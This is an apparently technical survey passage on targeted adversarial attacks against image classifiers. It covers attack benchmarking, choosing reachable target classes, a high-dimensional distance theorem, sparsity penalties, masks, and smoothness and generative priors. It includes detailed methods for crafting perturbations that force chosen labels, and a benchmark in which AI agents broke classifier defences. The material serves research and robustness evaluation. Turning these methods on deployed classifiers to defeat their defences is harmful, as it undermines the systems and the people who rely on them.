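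Evaluators also need to check that their attack software works. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, giving each the same maximum number of model queries and keeping the best image from every run. It found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack often gave different results.

Their score uses a curve of robust accuracy against budget. A stronger attack leaves a smaller area under the curve. The reference curve takes the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each image. With A as the area for the tested attack, A* as the reference area and B as the area if no attack had worked, the score is

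(B − A) / (B − A*)

If B is 0.09, A* is 0.03 and A is 0.05, the attack scores 0.67. A score of 1 means that no other attack in the comparison found a smaller perturbation for any image, though a smaller one may exist. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences by dealing with imbalanced gradients, in which one part of the loss dominates the other and pushes the search in the wrong direction.

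A fixed attack can also fail because different defences may need different attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried to design attacks specifically against them. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that attacks tailored to a defence cannot be automated.

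Researchers can now test that conclusion with language models. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents a description and the code of each defence and asked them to produce adversarial images. In March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 implementations from research projects. The best agent on the research code broke 21%. Giving the agents the published paper on how to break a defence did not help much, so knowing the right attack was not their main difficulty.

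## Which target classes can be reached, and at what cost

An attack with a suitable loss and a thorough search still fails if no image within the budget receives the target label. The budget an attacker needs differs between target classes, and the logits of the unmodified image predict it only roughly.

### The nearest class in a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes the logit of class c as w_c · x + b_c, where w_c holds one weight per pixel value and b_c is a constant. If s is the source class, the L2 distance from the image to the boundary with class t is

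d(t) = (z_s − z_t) / ‖w_t − w_s‖₂

The numerator is the gap between the two logits. The denominator is how fast that gap closes when the image moves along w_t − w_s, the most effective direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) built the DeepFool attack on this formula.

Another class can require a smaller perturbation than the runner-up, even though the runner-up has the smallest logit gap. Suppose a linear classifier gives the dog photograph logits of 8 for dog, 6 for fox and 1 for teapot. Dogs and foxes look alike, so their weights are similar, and most changes that raise the fox's logit also raise the dog's.

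| Class | Gap to dog | Length of the weight difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Teapot | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |

With an L2 budget of 3.7, an attacker can turn this dog into a teapot but not into a fox.

The ranking also depends on the norm. For an L-infinity budget, the denominator becomes the L1 norm of the weight difference, which is the sum of its absolute values. Suppose the fox's weight difference is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the teapot's over 300 of them. The L1 norms are then 27.7 for the fox and 34.6 for the teapot. The fox is 0.072 away (about 18 grey levels) and the teapot 0.20 (about 52), so the fox is nearer again.

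The formula only measures how far the image must move for the target to outscore the source class. That is enough to find the nearest class, because no other class can have overtaken the source by then. Any other target may still have to outscore a third class. Suppose "coffee mug" has a logit of 0, which is 1 below the teapot's, and weights that differ from the dog's by a length of 2 but from the teapot's by only 0.1. The mug's logit equals the dog's after the image moves a distance of 4, but the image must move at least 1/0.1 = 10 for it to equal the teapot's. A target is therefore hard to reach if a very similar class already scores higher.

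In a deep network, the gradients of the logits take the place of the weights, and they change as the image moves. DeepFool therefore recalculates the distances to the boundaries at every step and moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary until the label changes. It lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

DeepFool's results show that the nearest class is usually one of the highest-ranked wrong classes, but not always the runner-up. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) tested DeepFool on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. On ResNet-50, 65.79% of DeepFool's images received the label of the original runner-up, compared with 41.10% for the single-step fast gradient sign method. At least 92.10% of DeepFool's images ended in one of the four highest-ranked wrong classes.

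### How evaluations choose a target

Carlini and Wagner reported results for three choices of target: a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class to reach and the hardest. With their logit-difference loss on MNIST, the average L2 norm of the perturbation was 1.94 for the easiest targets, 3.47 for random ones and 6.03 for the hardest. The choice of target alone can therefore change the measured perturbation size for the same network by about a factor of three.

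Another common target is the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this choice as an automatic way to pick a very dissimilar class and so get "more interesting mistakes", such as labelling a dog as an airplane. Evaluators still use it. *AGFT* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that match images with text, tests against both random and least-likely targets.

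The least likely class is usually harder to reach than the runner-up, but the difference can be small. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) compared target choices on 100 images, using several surrogate networks and a few queries to the victim. The attack reached both the runner-up and the target supplied with the test set for every image, with averages of 1.02 and 1.64 queries. It reached the least likely class for 97% of images, with an average of 2.20 queries. The supplied targets had probabilities close to zero, so on a dataset with many classes a random target is nearly as unlikely as the least likely one.

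Some classes are hard targets for almost any image. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacked five CIFAR-100 networks with perturbations computed on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Depending on the network, 85.0% to 95.6% of images received the label "bicycle" when it was the target, compared with 14.6% to 26.5% for "road". The paper attributes such differences to classifiers recognising some classes by colours or other broad features that a small perturbation can't easily imitate. This could explain the result for "road", since roads are grey and featureless. But the attack never used the five networks' gradients, so the perturbations for "road" may instead have transferred badly from CLIP.

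A bad target can even ruin an attack that would accept any wrong label. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, studied three attacks that see only the victim's probabilities. SimBA tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that help. Square Attack ran with cross-entropy instead of its usual margin loss. The third, Bandits, estimates gradients from the probabilities, and fixing a target did not help it. The researchers counted every misclassification as a success. On ResNet-50, with a budget of 8/255, SimBA and Square Attack gave these results:

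| What the attack aims at | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the source class only | 43% | 81% |
| A random wrong class | 14% | 53% |
| The leading wrong class after a short untargeted start | 70% | 94% |
| The class where an earlier untargeted run had ended | 70% | 95% |

Without a target, these two attacks lower the source class's probability while the second most likely class keeps changing, so progress towards one class is partly lost when another replaces it. Fixing the target early prevents this. The short untargeted phase at the start made little difference, since targeting the second most likely class for the unmodified image worked almost as well.

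The margin loss already raises the score of the strongest competing class at every step. In a longer test, Square Attack with the margin loss succeeded on 98.7% of images with or without a fixed target, while fixing a target raised the success rate with cross-entropy from 85.0% to 98.0%. Choosing a target also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained networks. Tariolle and Yger found that, for most images on these networks, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or never did, whichever class it targeted.

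### Ranking targets by gap and gradient

AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class, but on ImageNet it leaves out 990. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose the nine classes with the linear formula instead. For each image, MALT works like this:

1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits.
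2. Compute the gradient of each class's logit with respect to the pixels, and subtract the gradient of the source class's logit.
3. Divide the gap between the two logits by the norm of this difference.
4. Run AutoPGD with the targeted DLR loss towards the nine classes with the smallest results, stopping at the first success.

DeepFool recomputes the formula at each step, while MALT applies it once and then searches with a stronger attack. In two of the ImageNet examples where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded by targeting classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

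The targeted attack MALT rarely succeeds on an image where AutoAttack fails. Melamed and colleagues tested both on four CIFAR-100 networks and five ImageNet networks from RobustBench. MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and lowered robust accuracy by a further 0 to 0.07 percentage points. On the best ImageNet network, robust accuracy fell from 59.90% to 59.84%, a difference of three images out of 5,000. Scoring all 1,000 classes as possible targets, instead of 100, gave the same figure.

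MALT also ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100, mainly because it leaves out three of AutoAttack's four attacks. Very little of the speedup comes from choosing better targets. If no attack succeeds early, AutoAttack needs 9,727 passes (forward or backward) through the network: 5,000 for Square Attack, 2,727 for FAB, 200 for AutoPGD with cross-entropy and 1,800 for targeted AutoPGD. MALT uses 100 passes to score the classes, then the same 1,800 for targeted AutoPGD.

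The fairest test of the ranking is therefore against AutoAttack's targeted AutoPGD on its own. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, ran that attack on two of the same CIFAR-100 networks. They also tested an untargeted attack of their own, which starts with cross-entropy, briefly pushes away from the tenth-ranked class, and then switches to the untargeted DLR loss. Combining the two papers gives these robust accuracies, where lower means a stronger attack:

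| Network | All of AutoAttack | Nine targets by logit | Nine targets by MALT | Improved untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 38.83% | 38.81% | 38.79% | 38.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.70% | 42.66% | 42.88% |

Ranking target classes with MALT instead of by logit fools classifiers on two to four more images out of 10,000, and Melamed and colleagues mention random variation between runs on this dataset. The untargeted attack is nearly as strong as the attack with nine targets and takes about a sixth of the time. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found that it left robust accuracy 0.01 to 0.70 points higher across twelve networks, but they did not test it on ImageNet, where the choice of nine targets should matter most.

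An attack that looks for the easiest class doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular label, although MALT's score could help predict whether that label can be reached. An evaluator who runs only MALT could miss gradient masking, because MALT doesn't include a gradient-free attack like Square Attack, which exposed the masking in k-winners-take-all. RobustBench still ranked networks with AutoAttack in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (2026) used its results.

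MALT's score is useful only if the gradients at the original image stay roughly the same near the boundary. Melamed and colleagues prove that they do for two-layer networks whose training images lie in a low-dimensional subspace, under further assumptions about the activation function and training. In large networks, they measured how much the gradient changed between the original image and the edge of the perturbation budget. The change was small in random directions and larger in adversarial ones. On average, it was about the same for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many values. They take this as support for near-linearity, but their definition requires the change to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, and they found only that it didn't increase.

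### How much further a chosen label is

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured the extra cost of targeted attacks at different image sizes. They prepared three datasets:

- **VegSeed** has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- **Food-30** has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- **ResynthDB** has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the classifier must tell which of ten generators made each one.

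Every image was shrunk to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side, which changed the number of input values but kept the picture the same. At each size, the experiments used four architectures (MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a CLIP model with a small classifier on top), each under four separate treatments: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and removal of noise from the input. Over three datasets, this makes 192 trained networks.

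Their attack is PGD under L2 with a budget so large that the projection never takes effect. It takes up to 5,000 small steps and stops at the first success, so it measures how much the image had to change. They recorded the mean squared error, the average of the squared changes to the pixel values, and reported the error at which the attack had succeeded on 90% of the attacked images. To compare targeted with untargeted attacks, they used the most robust network for each dataset and size. The table shows the targeted error divided by the untargeted error, first averaged over the target classes and then for the hardest one.

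| Dataset | Targets | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

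The error is squared, so the ratio of distances is the square root of each figure. An average target is between 1.5 and 2 times as far as the nearest wrong label the attack found, and the hardest target is at most about 2.5 times as far. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST figures are similar for random targets, at 1.8 times the distance of the easiest class, but higher for the hardest, at 3.1 times. An attacker who knows how large an untargeted perturbation has to be under L2 can multiply that size by these ratios to get a first estimate for a targeted one.

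The changes are small in absolute terms. On VegSeed at 400 pixels, the untargeted attack typically changes each pixel value by 1.7 grey levels, and the average targeted attack by 2.5. At 64 pixels, the figures are 6.6 and 12.9. The researchers also compared every pair of source and target classes and found that the attack could achieve all of them in practice.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the extra cost tends to fall as images get larger. The Food-30 results support this best, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every size and the average ratio fell with each increase in size. On VegSeed, an EfficientNet was the most robust network at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 was the most robust at the larger sizes, so part of the fall may come from the change of network.

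On ResynthDB the average ratio falls, then rises above its starting point. The researchers attribute this to numerical fluctuations, since the perturbations at 400 pixels are tiny. But the network also changes, from MobileNet to EfficientNet at 256 pixels and then to CLIP with JPEG compression at 400. CLIP also resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it. Results for one architecture at all four sizes would show which explanation is right.

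### A theorem about the extra distance

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the extra change to an image needed to reach a chosen label, rather than any wrong label, becomes negligible in high dimensions. The proof treats all possible images with n pixel values as a cube with sides of length 1. The share of the cube that a class's region fills equals the probability that the classifier gives that label to an image of pure random noise. The first condition is that every region fills at least a share V₀, which must not shrink as n grows.

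The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional cubes called concentration of measure. If a set fills at least half the cube, then all but a share e^(−πε²) of the cube lies within an L2 distance ε of it. A class's region is usually much smaller than half, so the argument takes three steps:

1. Expand the target's region by a distance ε₀ just large enough that e^(−πε₀²) is below V₀. The expanded region must fill at least half the cube. Otherwise the rest of the cube would fill more than half, and all but a share smaller than V₀ would lie within ε₀ of it. The target's region lies entirely beyond that distance, so it would be smaller than V₀, which contradicts the first condition.
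2. Expand by a further distance ε. Now all but a share e^(−πε²) of the cube lies within ε + ε₀ of the target's region.
3. Move from the cube to real images. If the probability density of the source class is nowhere higher than U, at most a fraction U · e^(−πε²) of its images are further away than that.

For an untargeted attack, the corresponding argument needs only the distance ε, because everything outside the source class's region normally fills more than half the cube. The extra distance for a chosen target is therefore about

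ε₀ = √( ln(1/V₀) / π )

If 1,000 classes divided the cube equally, each would have a share of V₀ = 0.001, and the extra distance would be 1.48. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, this is about one grey level per value. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is nearly seven grey levels per value. The extra distance does not depend on image size, but the distance corresponding to a given mean squared error grows with √n, where n is the number of values in the image. The extra distance therefore matters less as images get larger.

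As a rough check, the Food-30 measurements can be converted from mean squared error to L2 distance. At 64 pixels, the untargeted distance is 1.97 and the average targeted distance is 3.71. At 400 pixels, they are 5.21 and 8.46. The extra distance grows from about 1.7 to about 3.2, whereas the formula would give 1.04 at every size if the 30 classes had equal shares. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares two guarantees, not any particular network's actual distances. But it suggests that the ratios fall for some reason other than a fixed extra distance.

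### Whether real classes meet the conditions

The guarantee is useful only if U is not too large, meaning that the images of a class must spread widely through the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by enclosing the images of each class in a box aligned with the directions in which they vary most. They computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

so that the volume is e^(−λn). Measuring such a box requires more images than there are pixel values. They therefore used smaller pictures, of 32 to 96 pixels, and made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96. A positive λ already means that the class occupies an exponentially small part of the cube, and here that part shrinks even faster as the pictures grow.

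A class confined to a volume of e^(−λn) must have a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere. The theorem's guarantee then applies only if the mean squared error exceeds λ/π. For VegSeed at 32 pixels, that threshold is 0.25, enough to turn any picture into the same flat grey. Real attacks succeeded with errors of about 0.0001 to 0.000001. The estimate of λ is rough because the altered copies are a poor substitute for new photographs, but it would have to be thousands of times too high for the guarantee to apply to errors that small. The researchers accept that the theorem's assumptions fail for real images, and leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks make larger images easier to attack.

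The condition on V₀ is also doubtful. They argue that an accurate classifier with a fixed number of classes must give each class a substantial share of the cube. But accuracy is measured on photographs, which by their own measurements fill almost none of the cube. A classifier could label every photograph correctly and still give nearly all noise images one label. If the target's share shrank with the dimension n as e^(−0.01n), the extra distance would grow with √n and amount to about 14 grey levels per value at every image size.

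An evaluator can partly test this condition by classifying random noise images and counting the labels. If none of a million images receives the target label, the target class's share of noise images is probably below three in a million. The theorem's extra distance depends on how small that share is, and this sample can't distinguish one in ten million from an exponentially small share.

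## Constraining the shape of the perturbation and adding priors

A norm budget limits only the size of a perturbation. Many attackers also want the smallest change that works, a change to only a few pixels, or a change without visible noise. They can add these requirements to the loss as penalties, restrict which perturbations the search may try, or build the perturbation from other quantities that give it the right form. Each method imposes a prior, an assumption about what the perturbation should look like. A prior can steer the search away from noisy solutions and towards others that also succeed. It can also shrink the allowed set until it contains no image that the classifier gives the target label.

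### How the penalty's weight decides the outcome

Carlini and Wagner write the attack as a sum of two terms:

minimise D(δ) + c · f(x + δ) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

D measures the size of the perturbation, f is the loss for the target class, and c sets how much the loss counts.

Suppose the source class's logit leads the target's by 6 and no other class is close. The gradient of this gap has an L2 norm of 3, so moving a distance r in the best direction reduces the gap to 6 − 3r. With the squared L2 norm as the penalty, the attack minimises

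r² + c(6 − 3r)

The derivative is 2r − 3c, so the minimum is at r = 1.5c and the remaining gap is 6 − 4.5c. At c = 1 the gap only shrinks to 1.5, so the classifier still picks the source class. More steps would not help, because r is already at the exact minimum of this sum. The attack crosses the boundary once c exceeds 4/3, at a distance of 2.

In general, the weight c must exceed twice the gap divided by the squared norm of the gradient. A target with a gap of 12 would need c to exceed 8/3. An attacker who uses the same c for every image may therefore reach the easy targets but only weaken the source class on the hard ones.

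A very large c can instead make the perturbation larger than necessary. When Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. They explain that a large c makes the first steps follow whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, regardless of how large the perturbation becomes, and the search then settles on a poor solution. A large c does no harm in the linear example if the loss stops falling just past the boundary, as the margin loss does.

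They therefore look for the smallest c that works, using a binary search:

1. Choose a value of c and run the whole attack.
2. If the image receives the target label, keep it if its perturbation is the smallest so far, and try a smaller c.
3. If it doesn't, try a larger c.
4. Repeat, narrowing the interval between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked.

In the linear example, a search between 0 and 4 would try 2 (success), 1 (failure), 1.5 (success) and 1.25 (failure), converging on 4/3. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 such rounds of 10,000 steps each. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one they found for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

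No fixed c works well if the gradient of the loss changes greatly during the optimization. When Carlini and Wagner used the target's probability as the loss, the initial gradient was so small that c had to average about a million. That value was far too large near the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner also had to change the penalty for the L-infinity norm. This norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel value, so its gradient affects one value at a time, and the search kept shrinking one change while another grew. They instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes fell below it. They set c by starting from a very low value and doubling it until the attack succeeded.

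### Penalties that concentrate the change

Different penalties produce perturbations with different shapes. In the formulas below, δ_g is the part of the perturbation inside one group of pixels, such as a small square.

| Penalty | Formula | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | ‖δ‖₂² | Small changes almost everywhere |
| Elastic net | λ₁‖δ‖₂² + λ₂‖δ‖₁ | Many pixel values stay exactly the same |
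| Group lasso | Σ_g ‖δ_g‖₂ | Whole groups stay exactly the same |
| Group count | number of groups with any change | Few groups change, by any amount |
| Total variation | sum of absolute differences between neighbouring changes | Smooth areas with few edges |

The squared L2 penalty rarely leaves a value unchanged because its slope falls to zero as the change shrinks, so even a pixel with a tiny effect on the loss gets changed a little. The L1 norm has the same slope however small the change is, so a value changes only if its effect on the weighted loss exceeds λ₂. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma et al., 2017) combined the two norms in the elastic-net attack.

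*Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to groups of pixels. The attack slides a square mask across the image, 13 by 13 pixels for ImageNet, and penalises the L2 norm of the changes in each square. If the mask moves by its own width, a 299 by 299 image has 529 separate squares. Smaller moves make the squares overlap, which gave less sparse perturbations in the paper's tests.

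Gradient descent handles this penalty badly because the penalty has no derivative where a square's change is zero, which is where most squares should end up. The method therefore keeps several copies of the perturbation. It shrinks one to reduce the L2 penalty, keeps another within the budget and the valid pixel range, shrinks a third square by square, and updates a fourth with gradient steps on the loss. Additional terms pull the copies together until they match.

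The square-by-square update multiplies the changes in each square by max(1 − θ/a, 0), where a is the norm of those changes and θ grows with the penalty's weight. If θ is 0.1, changes with norm 0.5 shrink to 80% of their size, and changes with norm 0.08 become zero.

On CIFAR-10 with random targets, this structured attack changed an average of 487 of the 3,072 pixel values, compared with 2,956 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The L2 norms were almost the same, at 0.353 and 0.347, and both attacks succeeded every time. Sparsity costs more on ImageNet. In their later work on promotion and suppression, Xu and colleagues measured these averages on ResNet:

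| Attack | Values changed | L1 norm | L2 norm | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 268,117 | 184 | 0.70 | 0.028 |
| Elastic net | 66,584 | 43 | 1.52 | 0.234 |
| Structured | 30,823 | 120 | 1.25 | 0.105 |

The largest changes correspond to about 7, 60 and 27 grey levels. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker could use a typical Carlini–Wagner perturbation from this test but neither of the sparser ones.

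An attacker who wants a sparse perturbation has to impose sparsity during the search. When Xu and colleagues removed the smallest changes from finished Carlini–Wagner perturbations until they were as sparse as the structured ones, only 6.7% still worked. Their later experiments showed that rerunning the attack on only the most influential squares works almost as well as the unrestricted attack. The attack can do without the small changes, but only if the remaining ones grow to compensate.

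The group lasso also penalises the size of the changes in the groups it keeps. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) instead counts the changed groups and limits each pixel's change separately with an L-infinity budget. A square whose change has norm 0.5 then gets the same penalty as one whose change has norm 0.05. The count is harder to minimise because it jumps whenever a group becomes zero.

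Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which minimizes the number of changed pixels, avoids this jump by removing pixels from the perturbation one at a time. It runs their L2 attack, multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed, and freezes the least useful pixel at its original value. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails. On ImageNet, it changed an average of 410 of about 89,000 pixels when the target class was random and 5,200 when it was the least likely class.

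### Masks and patches

A mask m limits which values the perturbation may change. It has a 1 for each value that may change and a 0 for every other, and PGD multiplies its step by m. The mask can be fixed in advance or searched for during the attack. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) searches for it by giving each row, column, patch or other pattern a switch that determines whether the attack may change it.

Under a linear approximation, the L2 distance an attack needs is the gap divided by the norm of the gradient inside the mask. In the earlier example, the gap was 6 and the full gradient had a norm of 3. If the mask contains a quarter of the squared norm, the norm inside it is 1.5. The distance needed doubles from 2 to 4, and the smallest sufficient c rises from 4/3 to 16/3. With an L2 budget of 3, the mask would make an otherwise successful attack fail, however well it searched.

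Excluding the least influential squares had little effect on the Carlini–Wagner attack but a larger one on the iterated sign method. When Xu and colleagues tested the sign method with this restriction on ResNet, the number of values it changed fell from about 266,000 to 61,000, but the average largest change rose from 0.017 to 0.035 and 3.3% of the attacks failed. An average maximum of 0.035 is about 9 grey levels, so a budget of 8/255 would have allowed the original perturbation but not the confined one.

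They also confined an attack from "flatworm" to "knot" to the 30% of the original photograph that counted most towards "flatworm". The peak distortion, meaning the largest L2 norm in any square, rose from 0.25 to 1.2, a factor of 4.8. Squeezing an evenly spread perturbation into that area without changing its total L2 norm would raise the peak by a factor of only 1.8. A more likely reason for the rise is that the attack also had to promote "knot", which depended on pixels outside the area.

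A square of 13 by 13 colour pixels has 507 values. If each value can change by at most 8/255, the L2 norm of the changes cannot exceed 0.71, so the confined perturbation would not fit within this budget. Another perturbation inside the region might. Xu and colleagues report this test for only one image, so it shows that a mask chosen for the source class can make a targeted attack require a much larger perturbation, but not how often such a mask makes the attack impossible.

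A patch attack restricts the perturbation to one area but lets the pixels there take any value. If the picture is mid-grey, each value in the patch can change by 0.5, about 16 times the usual 8/255. In a linear approximation where every pixel has equal influence, a patch covering one sixteenth of the image (56 by 56 pixels in a 224 by 224 image) has about the same effect as a perturbation of 8/255 everywhere. Xu and colleagues exclude patch attacks from their comparisons because the patch is plainly visible.

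### Smooth and low-frequency perturbations

Neither the L2 nor the L-infinity norm distinguishes noise from a smooth change. Suppose an attacker changes only a 10 by 10 block of grey pixels. Raising every pixel by ε gives a total variation of 40ε, all of it at the edges of the block. Raising and lowering alternate pixels by ε in a checkerboard gives 400ε, although each norm is the same for both changes. A total variation penalty therefore favours the smooth change, provided that this change lowers the loss enough.

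Instead of adding a penalty, the attacker can smooth the gradient before each step or keep only its low frequencies, which vary slowly across the image. In a white-box attack under L2, this reduces each step's first-order progress, because the raw gradient gives the fastest decrease for a step of fixed length. A smoothed gradient achieves a fraction of that decrease equal to the cosine similarity between the two gradients, so a similarity of 0.5 halves the progress. Smoothing only the gradient still lets the perturbation change from step to step, but keeping only low frequencies throughout shrinks the set of allowed perturbations, as a mask does.

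The smoother the gradient already is, the less progress is lost. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) replaced each square tile of the gradient with its average and compared the result with the original gradient on 5,000 ImageNet images. The two pointed in fairly similar directions, even with large tiles.

One experiment tested how accurate a gradient needs to be by giving a random 20% of its values the correct sign and choosing the remaining signs at random. A single step with a budget of 0.05 still made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images. These attacks were untargeted. A targeted attack usually has to move the image further and may tolerate less error in the gradient.

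### Building the perturbation from several resolutions

A parameterisation can make every possible result satisfy a constraint. Carlini and Wagner, for example, write each pixel value as (tanh w + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w, so the attack needs no clipping. If the program clips values inside the loss instead, a value that moves beyond 1 has no gradient and can get stuck there. On MNIST with random targets, however, the tanh formula did not produce smaller perturbations than ordinary projection. The average L2 norm was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with projection.

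Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use a parameterisation to favour recognisable pictures. They build an image from components at many resolutions, from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) )

Each component Pᵣ is a small picture of r by r pixels, which the program enlarges to full size. The search changes all the components at once so that the image–text model CLIP represents the resulting image similarly to a written description.

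This prior changes how quickly the search moves towards different patterns. It still allows noisy images, because the full-resolution component can produce any pattern on its own. For example, two pixels might have values a + p₁ and a + p₂, where a is the shared low-resolution component. If an ordinary gradient step would raise the pixels by 3 and 1, then p₁ and p₂ rise by 3 and 1, and a rises by their sum, 4. The pixels therefore rise by 7 and 5. Their average rises three times as much as in the ordinary step, but the difference between them is the same. With many resolutions, broad shapes are boosted repeatedly and fine noise is boosted very little.

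Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search. Changing the pixels directly produced noise. Using three CLIP models together with random shifts and added noise produced some structure, and adding the resolution components produced recognisable pictures. The full method took 100 steps. In one example, the strength of the picture's spatial frequencies fell off roughly with the square of the frequency, as it does in natural photographs.

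This is good evidence that the prior changes what the search finds, but weak evidence about targeted attacks on a classifier, because the comparison consists of pictures and the goal was similarity to a text in CLIP, without a target label or a small budget. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, and they acknowledge having no complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial noise. The two-pixel calculation explains the preference for broad shapes, but not why these shapes resemble the description.

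Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, measured success more systematically, though Fort co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent test. The researchers adjusted a grey image so that its activations in one layer of Gemma 3, a model that processes both images and text, resembled those for a word such as "Jupiter". They then asked GPT-5 what the picture showed, giving it the category as a hint. When the images were made using layer 1 of Gemma 3, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons. It recognised almost none of the famous people or nationalities, whichever layer was used.

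Wybitul and colleagues warn that their priors may sometimes be too restrictive, and that a failure may come from the search rather than the model. The resolution components do not exclude any pattern, but the search has only 600 steps, must succeed despite random shifts and noise, and initially favours the centre of the picture. Any of these could prevent it from finding a suitable image.

### Generative models as priors

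A generative model G turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image. An attacker can search over z instead of the pixels:

minimise L(G(z), t) + λ‖G(z) − x‖₂² over z

If a generator has learned to produce photographs, most of its outputs avoid the fine noise of an ordinary attack. Fort and Whitaker describe how users of VQGAN-CLIP made and edited pictures by using CLIP to guide a search through a generator's inputs. These users soon found that random changes to the image made the search more stable. Athalye and colleagues likewise searched the outputs of Defense-GAN for images that the defence should leave unchanged.

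This prior can greatly shrink the allowed set. A generator with 500 inputs can vary an image in at most 500 independent directions, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. The generator may be unable to produce any image close enough to the source photograph to meet the budget, in which case no output is acceptable, whatever its label. The attacker can check this first by minimising ‖G(z) − x‖ without the classification loss. If even the closest output, G(z₀), is too far away, the attacker can instead add the difference G(z) − G(z₀) to the original photograph.

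The pictures made with VQGAN-CLIP show that such a search can produce recognisable images, but not that it reaches target labels more often or in fewer steps than PGD with a small budget.

### Finding out whether the prior or the search failed

When an attack with a prior fails, the attacker should first run it without the prior, using the same loss, budget and number of steps. If the attack still fails, the prior is not the only problem. If it succeeds without the prior, the prior may have excluded every solution or merely made them harder to find.

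To distinguish these cases, the attacker can weaken the prior gradually, starting each run from the previous run's image. If a perturbation found with a loose mask still succeeds as the attacker tightens the mask back to its original size, the original mask allowed a solution that the first search missed. If every run fails below a certain mask size, there may be no solution at those sizes, but the failures don't prove it. Measuring how much of the gradient lies inside the mask gives a first estimate of how much larger the perturbation must be.

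The loss itself may also favour the wrong images. GPT-5 recognised almost none of the pictures synthesised using Gemma 3's middle layers. Wybitul and colleagues compared Gemma's representations of the words "apple" and "orange" with photographs of the fruits and with random noise. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both words were more similar to the noise than to any of the photographs, so even a perfect search for maximum similarity could move towards noise. InternVL 3 had no such anomaly, and its pictures remained recognisable in the middle layers.

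There is little evidence that a prior helps a white-box targeted attack converge. A direct test would run the attack with and without the prior, keeping the loss, budget and number of steps fixed, and compare how often the classifier predicts the target label. Fort and Whitaker compare pictures, and Wybitul and colleagues report recognition rates only with their priors in place.

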